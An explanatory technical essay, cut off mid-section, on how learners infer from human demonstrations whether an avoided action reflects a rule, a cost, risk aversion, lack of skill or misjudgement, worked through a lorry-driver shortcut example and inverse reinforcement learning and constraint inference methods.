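# Telling constraints apart from risk aversion and incompetence in human demonstration data

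## Demonstrations and the reasons for avoiding an action

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions a person, the demonstrator, took in them, from which a machine is supposed to learn a task. The learner is the machine, or the designer who draws conclusions on its behalf. Some demonstrations come from an operator steering a robot arm by remote control, others from a camera on a worker's head or a vehicle's position log. Engineers collect them because many skills are easier to show than to write down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning methods, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

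The supply of human demonstrations is now large, mostly because filming people is cheap. Collecting demonstrations by remote control requires a robot, a rig and a trained operator for every hour of data, and even a low-cost station costs about 20,000 dollars. Filming with a headset camera only requires someone to wear it while doing ordinary work. *HumanScale* (2026), a study of robot training on first-person video, draws on HumanNet, a collection of one million hours of human activity.

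An action may be missing from human demonstrations because it is illegal, because it is legal but dangerous or too expensive, or because the demonstrators were wrong about it or unable to do it well. To tell constraints apart from risk aversion and incompetence, a learner has to find out which of these reasons explains the absence. It will be needlessly cautious if it treats every missing action as prohibited, but it will eventually break an important rule if it attributes every absence to the demonstrators' quirks.

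### Copying behaviour and inferring reasons

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to use demonstrations, trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation. *Physical AI* gives the usual objective as minimising the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded situation-action pairs, where π(a | s) is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded action a in situation s. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, raising the probability of the recorded actions lowers the probability left for the rest. With enough data, an action that no demonstrator took in a familiar situation ends up with a probability near zero, whether the demonstrators avoided it to obey the law or because they were nervous.

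Copying the demonstrations may be good enough for a machine that will do the same job in the same place with the same abilities, but problems arise when any of these differ. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how small prediction errors accumulate until the robot reaches situations that the demonstrations hardly cover. It adds that the best policy for the expert may not be the best one for a learner with different dynamics, body or capabilities.

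That second point is one motive for inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns numerical scores to situations and actions to represent what the demonstrator wants. Once the designer has this function, the machine can use it to plan with its own abilities, even in places where nobody recorded any behaviour. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application. Google Maps used data on 110 million trips to estimate a route preference function with 360 million parameters, and its recommendations then improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

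A reward function carries over to a new setting only if it captures what people want, and it can easily capture other things. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of how researchers model travel, gives the example of a commuter who appears to avoid a tolled stretch of road. She may dislike the price, face a deadline at her child's school, lack access to a vehicle, not know about the road, or be avoiding congestion caused by other drivers. She may also have used the road during a gap in the GPS signal. An unrestricted reward model can treat all six explanations as if they were preferences.

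In constraint inference, the designer usually takes the reward function as known and looks for the prohibitions that best explain why people did not simply maximize it.

### The basic model of a choice

Nearly all of this work shares one model, the Markov decision process. At each step a person is in a situation s and picks an action a from a choice set A(s), which contains the actions the person could take, knew of and compared. The action earns an immediate reward r(s, a). It then leads to a new situation s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and these probabilities are the dynamics. They belong to a given person or machine: the same turn of the wheel may end differently in different hands. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value V of wherever it may lead, with a discount factor β slightly below one for later rewards:

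Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the possible next situations s′.

People do not pick the highest value every time, or at least they do not appear to. Softmax choice allows for this by making better actions more frequent without making them certain:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ), summed over all actions b in A(s).

σ controls how erratic the choices are and has the same units as the values. With two actions, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(advantage/σ). If σ is 5 minutes, the person chooses a road that is 5 minutes better on 73% of trips, and a road that is 20 minutes better on about 98%. As σ approaches zero, the person chooses the best action nearly every time. The formula comes from economics, where McFadden derived it for single choices in 1973 and Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987.

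Interpretations of σ differ. Rawat and Rust explain that economists assume the person always does what is best for her but sees things the observer does not, so her choices only look random from outside. Others attribute the randomness to imprecision in the person. Tran and colleagues point out that such interpretations share the same formula but lead to different predictions once circumstances change.

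Softmax gives every action in the choice set some probability, however bad the action is, because an exponential is never zero. An action has a probability of exactly zero only if it is removed from the choice set. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, represent a constraint by deleting the excluded actions from the set available in each situation and leaving the reward function unchanged.

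### A driver who never takes the shortcut

Suppose a lorry driver travels between the same two towns every working day. A mountain shortcut would save her 20 minutes, but she never takes it in a log of 100 trips. If we score each route by the minutes it saves compared with the main road, the shortcut starts at +20. The only serious risk on the shortcut is getting stuck, which subtracts 500.

The authorities may have closed the shortcut to lorries. That would be a constraint, a rule that excludes an action whatever its payoff. A driver who obeys it would stay on the main road even if the shortcut saved three hours instead of 20 minutes.

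Or the road is open, and any lorry that uses it has a 2% chance of getting stuck. The expected delay is 0.02 × 500 = 10 minutes, so on average the shortcut still gains 10. A driver who cared only about averages would take it. Risk aversion means preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with an equal or somewhat better average, and a common way to model it is exponential utility, in which a gain of x minutes is worth −exp(−kx). The coefficient k measures how cautious the person is. Put k at 0.005 per minute. The sure loss that this driver would find exactly as bad as the chance of getting stuck is then

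(1/0.005) × ln(0.98 + 0.02 × exp(0.005 × 500)) = 200 × ln(1.224) ≈ 40 minutes.

She counts an average loss of 10 minutes as 40, because one ruined day matters far more to her than many small savings. The shortcut is therefore worth 20 − 40 = −20 minutes to her, and she declines it.

A toll could also explain why she avoids the shortcut. A toll is a cost, meaning a finite loss from an action that a large enough benefit would outweigh. If paying the toll is as bad for her as losing 25 minutes, the shortcut has a net value of −5. She would pay the toll on a day when the main road was half an hour slower than usual.

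Incompetence, the last reason listed in the title, covers two conditions that a learner should distinguish. One is lack of skill, the inability to carry out an action as reliably as others do. Suppose this driver gets stuck on the hairpins 10% of the time, while a trained driver gets stuck 1% of the time. Her average loss from getting stuck is 50 minutes, which makes the shortcut worth −30 to her. The trained driver's average loss is 5 minutes, which makes it worth +15. She is right to avoid the shortcut, and neither driver needs to be risk-averse to make the right decision.

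Misjudgement is a wrong evaluation of an action that the person could carry out. Suppose a driver's figure is 1%, like the trained driver's, but she believes it is 10%. She too arrives at −30, but the true value is +15, so her mistake loses her a quarter of an hour every day. In the model, lack of skill changes the dynamics, whereas misjudgement changes only what the driver believes about them (or about the toll or the time saved).

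A driver may also avoid the road because she has never noticed the turning. She never evaluated the road, so neither misjudgment nor lack of skill explains her behavior. The road is missing from her choice set, as it is for the driver who obeys a ban. Unnoticed options cause their own estimation problems.

If the driver always takes the option she values most, each of these explanations produces the same log of 100 trips on the main road. Under softmax choice, the logs can differ slightly. The table uses a σ of 1 minute, which describes a fairly consistent driver, and values the gamble at its sure equivalent.

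| Reason | Where it enters the model | Value of the shortcut to the driver, in minutes | Chance of 100 trips without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | choice set | not compared | 100% |
| Risk aversion | valuation of uncertain outcomes | −20 | over 99.9% |
| Cost | reward function | −5 | 51% |
| Lack of skill | this driver's dynamics | −30 | over 99.9% |
| Misjudgement | believed dynamics | −30 (in truth +15) | over 99.9% |
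| Option never noticed | choice set | not compared | 100% |

Only the toll explanation fits noticeably worse than the ban, and the difference is small, since an empty log is about half as likely under the toll. If σ were 5 minutes, the toll-averse driver would take the shortcut on about 27 trips in 100, and an empty log would be strong evidence against the toll explanation. But a learner seldom knows σ or how much the driver minds paying, and if the toll felt like 60 minutes, an empty log would again be likely. This difficulty is general, and more trips of the same kind do not remove it.

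The right behaviour for a driverless lorry depends on why the human driver avoided the shortcut. If the road is closed, the lorry must keep off it. If there is a toll, the lorry should pay whenever the saving is worth more than the charge. If the driver lacked the skill for the hairpins, or had the skill but misjudged her chances, a lorry that handles them like a trained driver should use the shortcut every day. Risk aversion is a harder case because the lorry faces the same 2% risk as everybody else. Whether it should accept that risk depends on whether its owner shares the driver's caution, and a haulier with 300 lorries may well not.

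### Cases that straddle the categories

Real cases of avoidance are often harder to classify, and even the constraint inference literature does not always separate what a demonstrator may not do from what it cannot do. Scobee and Sastry count as constraints all behaviours that are "expressly forbidden or infeasible". Their example is a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates above 4 m/s² because of its engine. Treating both limits as constraints does no harm when predicting what that car will do, but it is a problem when teaching a car with a stronger engine, which must still obey the speed limit but can accelerate faster.

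Equipment can also limit a capable demonstrator. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, studied people who steer a robot arm with a joystick that moves only some of its axes at a time, which makes their movements slow and segmented. A robot that copied such demonstrations took 100 seconds to complete a pick-and-place task. It took 12 seconds when the researchers used the demonstrations only to measure progress towards the goal and let the robot find its own movements. Li and colleagues distinguish this from limited skill because the demonstrators do the best they can with the actions they have. In the terms used above, the joystick shrinks the choice set without anyone forbidding an action. A lorry too long for the hairpins would be a similar case.

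A rule enforced by a fine is harder to classify. The website Living Economics describes a sanction as a punishment for doing what is forbidden and a price as a cost for doing what is permitted. *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), a law review article by Cooter, takes its title from the same contrast. Many people treat a parking fine as the price of a convenience but don't see a drunk-driving fine that way, though both acts are illegal. Suppose the mountain road is closed to lorries, a patrol catches 2% of those that use it, and the fine hurts as much as a 500-minute delay. A driver who regards the fine as a price faces the same choice as in the 2% gamble. If she goes by averages, she will break the rule and gain 10 minutes a trip on average. If she has the cautious driver's utility function, she will keep to the main road, and her log will look like that of a driver who obeys because the road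 is closed and has never asked about the patrols. A learner that can read the road sign can therefore infer that a rule exists, but not that the rule is why a driver stays away. This may not matter for the machine's own behaviour, because the rule binds it either way, but it matters for anything else the designer wants to infer about the driver, such as how much risk she would accept on an open road.

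Some limits apply to an average rather than to single actions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint soft when some journeys may exceed the limit as long as the expected total stays below it. A haulage firm that tolerates a certain number of hours per year stuck on the mountain has set a soft constraint. It rules out no particular journey, so by the definition above it behaves more like a cost with a budget.

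Random outcomes also make it harder to distinguish a ban from a risk. A rule may forbid a situation instead of an action. For example, no lorry may be on the pass after dark. If the driver knows exactly how long the crossing takes, the rule amounts to a ban on setting out too late. If she doesn't, any afternoon departure might break the rule, and someone has to decide how high a probability of that is acceptable. Scobee and Sastry note that the meaning of a forbidden situation becomes less obvious once outcomes are random. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, address this by computing the likelihood of a constraint and the demonstrator's tolerance for risk in one calculation.

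A driver can also be both skilled and cautious. If the trained driver, who gets stuck 1% of the time, had the cautious driver's utility function, she would consider that risk as bad as losing about 21 minutes. That is slightly more than the 20 she would save, so she would stay on the main road. The shortcut is worth +15 to her on average, so an observer who knew her skill but ignored her caution would look for a ban or a mistake to explain her choice.

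Some bans exist because most people lack the skill to do something safely. Suppose the authorities closed the pass because ordinary lorry drivers get stuck there one time in ten. The ban and the risk of getting stuck are each enough to keep an ordinary driver away, so her log would not change if the authorities reopened the road. A trained driver who goes by averages avoids the pass only because of the ban, and would start using it as soon as it reopened. A driverless lorry that gets stuck 1% of the time is in the trained driver's position. It must obey the ban until the authorities grant an exemption, even though it faces little of the danger that led to the ban.

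## Why avoidance alone does not reveal its reason

A learner that watched the lorry driver forever would know exactly how often she takes each road in each situation, but more than one explanation may fit those frequencies. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, call two explanations observationally equivalent if they lead to the same choice probabilities. A model is identified if no two explanations are equivalent. When an action never occurs, a ban, a penalty, a cautious temperament and a false belief are equivalent, or so nearly equivalent that no learner could distinguish them using a realistic log.

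### Four explanations of one empty log

The shortcut saves 20 minutes but carries a 2% chance of losing 500 minutes. A driver who goes by averages, knows the odds and is allowed to use the road expects to save 10 minutes, so she takes it. Changing any one of these three conditions can make her avoid it every time.

For a constraint, delete the shortcut from her choice set, which leaves only the main road.

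A penalty leaves the choice set unchanged but subtracts c minutes from the reward for using the shortcut. The shortcut's value becomes 10 − c, so any c above 10 makes her avoid it if she always picks the best option. Under softmax choice with σ at 1 minute, c has to be about 19 to give a 99% chance that she never takes the shortcut in 100 trips, and about 24 for 10,000 trips. The required penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of trips, so a longer log does little to rule out a penalty.

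Risk aversion can also explain her avoidance. If she has the exponential utility function with caution coefficient k and no penalty, any k above about 0.0026 per minute makes her prefer losing 20 minutes for certain to risking getting stuck. This explanation works only if the avoided action can turn out worse than the alternative, since no amount of caution would explain refusing a road that always saves time.

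Finally, suppose she cares only about the average payoff but believes that her chance of getting stuck is q. The shortcut is then worth 20 − 500q to her, which is negative for any q above 4%, so she avoids it. If her belief is wrong, she will not find out from experience, because, as Magnac and Thesmar point out, people cannot observe the consequences of choices they never make. The learner cannot observe them either. If her true chance of getting stuck were above 4%, the same calculation would apply, but the reason would be lack of skill rather than a mistaken belief. A log without a single crossing contains no evidence about which reason is correct.

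A combination of penalty and believed risk can also explain why she avoids the shortcut. Neither an 8-minute penalty nor a believed risk of 2.5% would deter her alone, but together they lower the shortcut's value to −0.5. The learner can infer from the empty log only that the shortcut is either worth less to her than the main road or missing from her choice set.

Softmax gives every permitted action a nonzero probability, so only the ban guarantees that the shortcut never appears in the log. But if the shortcut is worth −20 to the driver and σ is 1 minute, she uses it about once in 485 million trips, or once in two million years at 250 trips a year.

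### What behaviour reveals about rewards

Even the actions that people do take leave the reward function partly open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward function that fits a given pattern of softmax behaviour. Suppose a learner knows the choice probabilities π(a | s), the dynamics, the discount factor β and the noise level σ. It can then pick any number v(s) for each situation, and exactly one reward function will produce the observed behaviour with those numbers as the values of the situations:

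r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over the possible next situations s′.

With n situations and k actions, there are n × k rewards to infer from behaviour. The action probabilities in each situation add up to one, so behaviour provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n rewards undetermined.

Suppose the driver dislikes something about the shortcut as much as losing 25 minutes, so that its net value is −5. It may be the awkward turning at the bottom or the rough descent on the far side. Anyone who takes the turning must also make the descent, so the shortcut has the same total value in either case, and she chooses it just as often whichever she dislikes. Now suppose a tunnel opens just after the turning, so that lorries no longer reach the descent. She will take the shortcut, now worth +20, if she dislikes the descent, but stay on the main road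 if she dislikes the turning.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, recovers the reward function up to a constant. But their results take the choice set and the dynamics as given, which rules out bans and false beliefs as explanations. They also require every action to have a positive probability, because the formula contains log π(a | s), which is not finite when the probability is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover actions that never occur. For such an action, the learner can put a lower limit on the penalty but no upper one.

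Collecting more demonstrations in the same place does not help. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the squared estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, if the reward is built from a fixed list of features. But their measure weights each kind of error by how much it worsens the fit. Confusing the turning with the descent does not worsen the fit, so that error has zero weight and can persist however large n becomes.

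Two decades earlier, economists had worked out what a learner must assume, beyond the behaviour itself, to infer rewards. Magnac and Thesmar prove that behaviour determines the rewards once the researcher fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences on choice, and the person's present and future preferences for one reference action. Each different way of fixing these gives a different set of rewards that fits the same data. They also cite Manski's result that any model of a person who plans ahead has an equivalent in which the person cares only about the present.

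The usual remedy is to assume that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in each situation. In Rust's classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, at a known price. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with a wrong anchor can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions. Kang is right when the model is used to describe existing choices, and Rawat and Rust are right when it is used to predict behaviour in new situations. In the lorry example, a researcher who anchors the descent at zero attributes the whole 25 minutes to the turning. The model still describes the driver's present choices correctly, but if the descent is what she minds, its forecast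 for the tunnel will be wrong.

Some questions can be answered without an anchor. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that softmax behaviour determines how much better one policy is than another in the same environment, because the undetermined part of the reward adds the same amount to both. Its method can also estimate how well people would do if some of their actions were taken away. Lifting a ban, however, adds an action that the data do not cover. The method requires every action to have at least some minimum probability, and the shortcut does not meet that requirement.

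### One model in two fields

These results come from economics and machine learning, but they apply to the same model. Economists call their version dynamic discrete choice, in which they estimate preferences from sequences of choices among a limited number of actions. Kang proves that it is equivalent to the usual softmax form of inverse reinforcement learning.

In the economists' version, what only the driver sees is a private bonus for each action, which varies from day to day. She takes the action with the highest sum of value and bonus. If the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then averaging over them gives the softmax formula. In the machine learning version, she chooses probabilities instead of actions. She maximises her average value plus σ times the entropy of those probabilities, which measures how evenly they spread over the actions. The solution is again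 softmax. In both versions, once the average bonus is set to zero, a situation has the value

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), summed over all actions a in A(s).

The same reward function therefore leads to the same values, choice probabilities and distribution of recorded journeys. We cannot tell from demonstrations which version is true, and an estimator built for one works for the other.

Rawat and Rust describe a recent study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of readers of serialised fiction, who weigh the cost of the next chapter against the pleasure of later ones. The study used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains one network to imitate behaviour and another to tell the imitation from the original. On its own, this method cannot reliably separate present from future rewards. The researchers therefore borrowed a reference point from economics, the option to stop reading, which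 is always available and has a known reward of zero.

According to Kang, without an anchor, the adversarial method separates the reward from the value of later situations only if four conditions hold. The reward must depend on the situation alone, the dynamics must be deterministic, the possible moves must connect the situations in the right way, and the training must reach an exact equilibrium. Even a 2% chance of getting stuck violates the second condition.

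When the fields share tools, they also share the assumptions behind them. The largest is that people know the true dynamics, meaning how likely each action is to lead to each situation. Economists call this rational expectations. By Rawat and Rust's count, a model with 10 situations and two actions has 211 unknown numbers, while behaviour supplies only 10. Of the unknowns, 200 describe what the person believes will follow from each action. If the researcher assumes these beliefs are correct, those 200 can be estimated from recorded outcomes.

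Newer methods that never estimate the dynamics implicitly make the same assumption, because they use recorded outcomes in place of what the person expected. An action that never occurs has no recorded outcomes, so the researcher has to get the odds from another source, such as breakdown records, and still has to assume that the driver knew them.

Researchers can estimate a demonstrator's beliefs, rather than assume them, if they assume the reward is known. A study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust cite set the reward at one for winning the game and zero for losing, then estimated what servers believed about their chances. Few learners have such good information about a demonstrator's aims. Rawat and Rust also note that little work tries to distinguish an inability to optimise from irrational beliefs, which is close to the distinction between lack of skill and misjudgement.

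### Preferences and planning errors

So far we have assumed that the driver does the best she can by her own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. They assume the learner knows the behaviour and the environment perfectly, so any remaining uncertainty cannot come from a lack of data.

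For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour given that reward function, because a planner may ignore the reward function entirely. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward function. The driver could be planning well to save time, or trying to waste time but planning badly. Observing her in more environments does not help, because a suitable planner exists for whatever she does there as well. Whatever policy a learner adopts based on its guess, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible.

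The obvious reply is that these explanations are absurdly contrived, and that a sensible learner would prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function together. They then construct three explanations that nobody would accept:

- The driver wants nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
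- She gets a reward of one for doing whatever she in fact does, and her planner always takes the largest immediate reward.
- She gets minus one for doing whatever she in fact does, and her planner always takes the smallest immediate reward.

All three explanations are close to the shortest possible, because any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and a few extra lines of code turn the behaviour into one of these three. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude these three, but other bad explanations could meet that requirement by dividing the complexity between the two parts.

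The last step is that the explanation people would endorse is longer. This step is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann state it as a conjecture. They argue that a realistic account of human error needs a great deal of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Centuries of work, they add, have not produced a simple formula for rationality, although someone may still find one.

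Even a preference for simple explanations cannot distinguish a reward function from its negative. We can reverse any explanation of a person's behaviour, so that she wants the opposite and her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants. The reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour, and the program that expresses it is barely longer. The only technical way around this is to choose a programming language in which the right explanation is very short, which requires already knowing which explanation is right.

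Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that inference may still be possible with a small number of normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. People must already share such assumptions, because they judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, yet cannot have derived these judgements from behaviour alone.

It also gives an example in which knowing how someone decides would help. Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will win, or she may want Bob to win and think, from his confident play, that he will. The action is the same, but she worked out the odds in the first case and watched Bob's face in the second. Similarly, it would help to know whether the lorry driver checks the road signs or the weather before she sets out.

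### How much the assumptions must contain

One modest assumption is that the lorry driver chooses better options more often, as in softmax choice. This excludes planners that ignore her wants or reverse them, but it does not distinguish between the ban, the penalty, the caution and the false belief, because in each of those cases she acts sensibly given what she wants and believes.

The learner could next assume that she cares only about time and money. This rules out a reward for doing whatever she happens to do, but a toll could still explain the log. The learner must also assume that she knows the odds, to rule out the false belief; that she goes by averages, to rule out caution; and that she considers the road open to her, to rule out a ban. The toll is then the only explanation left, but the learner can still infer only that she minds it more than losing 10 minutes.

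The learner infers a toll because its strong assumptions rule out every other reason for the avoidance, and under different assumptions it would have inferred a ban.

A weaker assumption is enough if something changes while the learner is watching. When the toll falls, the learner can assume that the driver hears about the new price and that her caution, beliefs and dislike of paying stay the same. The learner then has more observations from which to estimate the same few unknowns. Behaviour cannot prove this assumption either, because under a sufficiently strange planner, any reward function is compatible with avoiding the shortcut until the toll falls and using it afterwards. But the assumption is much easier to believe than the assumption that she knows every probability, and it has some support. Rawat and Rust cite a field experiment in which Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of this kind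 to the control group alone and accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour.

### When the ambiguity matters

As with copying, a wrong explanation causes trouble once conditions change. Rawat and Rust recount an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot from demonstrations and then disabled two of its legs. A method whose learned reward depended on the original dynamics failed completely, but one designed to keep the reward separate from the dynamics produced a new way to crawl.

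Four changes matter in practice for the lorry. The authorities may declare the road open. A recovery truck on the pass may halve the delay from getting stuck, to 250 minutes. A lower toll or a bonus from the haulier may make the shortcut cheaper by the equivalent of 10 minutes. A driverless lorry may take over that has the driver's aims and attitude to risk but correct beliefs, and that gets stuck only 1% of the time. The table shows the value of the shortcut, in minutes, to whoever is driving, with only one reason at work and one change made in each case.

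| Reason for the empty log | Road declared open | Getting stuck costs half as much | Shortcut 10 minutes cheaper | More skilled learner takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | uses it (+10) | stays away | stays away | stays away |
| Risk aversion | stays away (−20) | uses it (+10) | stays away (−10) | stays away (−1) |
| Cost | stays away (−5) | stays away (−5) | uses it (+5) | stays away (−5) |
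| Lack of skill | stays away (−30) | stays away (−5) | stays away (−20) | uses it (+15) |
| Misjudgement | stays away (−30) | stays away (−5) | stays away (−20) | uses it (+15) |
| Option never noticed | stays away | stays away | stays away | uses it (+15) |

The recovery truck affects the cautious driver so strongly because her dread of a delay grows faster than the delay. Halving the delay reduces the extra time she would accept to avoid the risk from 40 minutes to about 10. For the unskilled driver, who considers only the average delay, it falls from 50 minutes to 25.

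The entries depend on the numbers chosen. If the bonus were worth 35 minutes instead of 10, every driver would take the shortcut except the one who obeys a ban and the one who has never noticed the turning. The cautious learner's value of −1 is close to indifference. If that learner got stuck on only 0.5% of crossings, the shortcut would be worth +9 and the learner would take it. Whether a learner takes the shortcut therefore separates caution from lack of skill only within a certain range of skill.

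Lack of skill and misjudgement have identical rows. Separating them requires telling the driver her true odds of getting stuck. If she has been overestimating a 1% risk, she will start using the shortcut, but if she really does get stuck one time in ten, she will keep avoiding it.

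## How algorithms infer that an action is forbidden

A learner can infer that an action is forbidden from its absence in the demonstrations if it rules out other explanations in advance. Most constraint inference methods assume the reward function is known, so they classify an action as forbidden if people never take it even though it would have earned them more reward. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) explains that it needs this assumption because it is hard to say whether a person is "obeying a constraint, or maximizing a reward, or doing both". It therefore fixes the reward and estimates only the constraint.

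### Maximum likelihood constraint inference

Many later methods build on a method that Scobee and Sastry published in 2019. Their method starts from a nominal model, which includes the situations, actions, dynamics and rewards but not the constraints the learner is looking for. The designer can write a simple reward, such as one for reaching the goal quickly, or estimate one from demonstrations recorded before the constraint existed.

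The method applies softmax choice to whole journeys. A journey ξ with total reward R(ξ) has the probability

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)/σ) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(R/σ) over all permitted journeys.

This is exact only if every action has a certain outcome.

A candidate constraint forbids one situation, action or feature, such as driving on gravel. Adding it to the model removes every journey that would violate it. The remaining journeys keep their rewards, but the normalizing constant Z shrinks. If the removed journeys had a combined probability of p, the probability of each remaining journey is multiplied by 1/(1 − p). A constraint that removes a recorded journey is ruled out, because it would give the recorded data a probability of zero. The most likely constraint is therefore the one with the largest p among those that remove no recorded journey.

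Taken literally, this rule would forbid everything that nobody did. One remedy is to allow only constraints from a list of plausible ones, and another is to penalise large sets of constraints. Scobee and Sastry instead add small constraints one at a time:

1. Calculate what share of the expected journeys would involve each situation, action and feature at least once.
2. Among those that appear in no recorded journey, forbid the one with the largest share.
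3. Recalculate the expected journeys with the new constraint in place, and repeat.
4. Stop when the next constraint would improve the fit too little.

Choosing greedily like this can miss the best combination. But after two rounds, the chosen constraints cover at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would cover, and the guarantee never falls below 63% for any number of rounds.

The stopping rule measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution of journeys matches the recorded one. Adding a constraint lowers the divergence by −ln(1 − p), where p is the share of expected journeys the constraint covers. Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm stops when the best remaining candidate covers less than about 9.5% of expected journeys. This calculation does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so the algorithm can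 ban a road as easily when three journeys happen to miss it as when 300 do. In their simulations, false constraints were more common when there were few demonstrations.

In a simulated grid of 81 squares, with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm inferred only true constraints but did not find all of them. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because the goal was in the bottom right corner, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move anyway. The method can only find constraints that stop demonstrators from doing something they would otherwise have done.

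Scobee and Sastry also applied the method to recorded paths of 16 volunteers who had walked around an obstacle on the floor. They estimated the reward from walks across the same space without the obstacle, then divided the floor into squares one foot wide. The algorithm found the centre of the obstacle, but it also marked three squares outside it. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle but might also have marked more squares outside it. Recording walks without the obstacle makes this design stronger than one that uses a single log, because anything people already preferred to avoid would have shown up in those walks. But the detours don't show whether the walkers considered the obstacle impassable or merely unpleasant to step over.

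### How an unknown toll becomes a ban

Suppose the mountain shortcut has a toll, but the learner's model omits it and rates the shortcut 20 minutes better than the other road. If σ is 5 minutes, the model predicts that the driver will take the shortcut on about 98% of trips.

A trip on the main road has a probability of 1.8% if the shortcut is open and 100% if it is closed, so each such trip multiplies the odds of a ban by about 56. Two trips multiply them by about 3,100, and 100 trips by a number with 175 digits. A learner that initially rated a ban a thousand times less likely than an open road would rate the ban more likely after two trips.

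The stopping rule does not prevent the mistake, because adding the ban lowers the divergence by ln 56, or about 4, which is 40 times the threshold.

Suppose the learner also considers a toll that the driver minds as much as losing 60 minutes. The shortcut would then be worth −40 to her, and she would take it about once in 3,000 trips. 100 trips without the shortcut therefore favour a ban over this toll by a factor of only 1.03. Although the log is overwhelming evidence that the road is not both free and open, it gives the learner almost no help in distinguishing a ban from a toll.

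The factor of 56 is the same whether the explanation is a toll, fear of the hairpins or failure to notice the turning, because the calculation uses only the learner's own figure of +20. But the factor depends heavily on σ. It is 3.7 if σ is 20 minutes and about 485 million if σ is 1 minute. Scobee and Sastry treat σ as part of the reward function that the designer supplies.

A smaller toll produces a different mistake. If the driver minds the toll as much as 25 extra minutes of travel, she takes the shortcut on about 27 trips in 100. The method can only learn a constraint that every demonstration obeys, so one of these trips rules out a ban. The learner then reports no constraint and keeps predicting that she will take the shortcut 98% of the time. The method mistakes a high toll for a ban and misses a low one because its reward function is fixed and can't account for a cost the designer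 forgot.

Experiments rarely test whether an algorithm can tell a forbidden action from one that is allowed but penalized. As Liu and colleagues describe, researchers usually take a simulated environment and add a constraint, for example that a robot must not go beyond a certain point. They then train an expert to obey the constraint and check whether the algorithm can recover it. The constraint is the expert's only reason for staying away, so a good score shows that the algorithm can locate a constraint when there is one, but not that it can distinguish a constraint from a penalty.

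Even with a correct reward function, demonstrations may not identify a unique constraint. Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed and illustrate it with three different forbidden regions that explain the same path equally well. Most methods select the smallest region that accounts for the path's detour.

### Tolerating a small chance of breaking the rule

When outcomes are uncertain, a driver can break a rule without choosing to. McPherson and colleagues allow for this with a chance constraint. If x is a forbidden situation, an action is permitted only if

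P(next situation is x | current situation, action) ≤ ψ(x).

The threshold ψ(x) is the highest probability of entering x in one step that the demonstrator tolerates. At zero, she takes no action that could lead directly to x, and at one, there is no restriction. The method removes any action whose probability of entering x exceeds the threshold. It then applies softmax to the remaining actions at each step instead of to whole trajectories, because the demonstrator chooses her actions but their outcomes are partly random.

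The learner has to estimate ψ(x) as well as finding x. A lower threshold can only remove more actions, and removing actions that nobody took never makes the recorded ones less likely. The lowest threshold that permits all the recorded actions therefore always wins. McPherson and colleagues set ψ(x) to the larger of two numbers:

- the highest probability of entering x that any recorded action carried;
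- the lowest threshold that still leaves at least one action available in every situation from which x can be reached.

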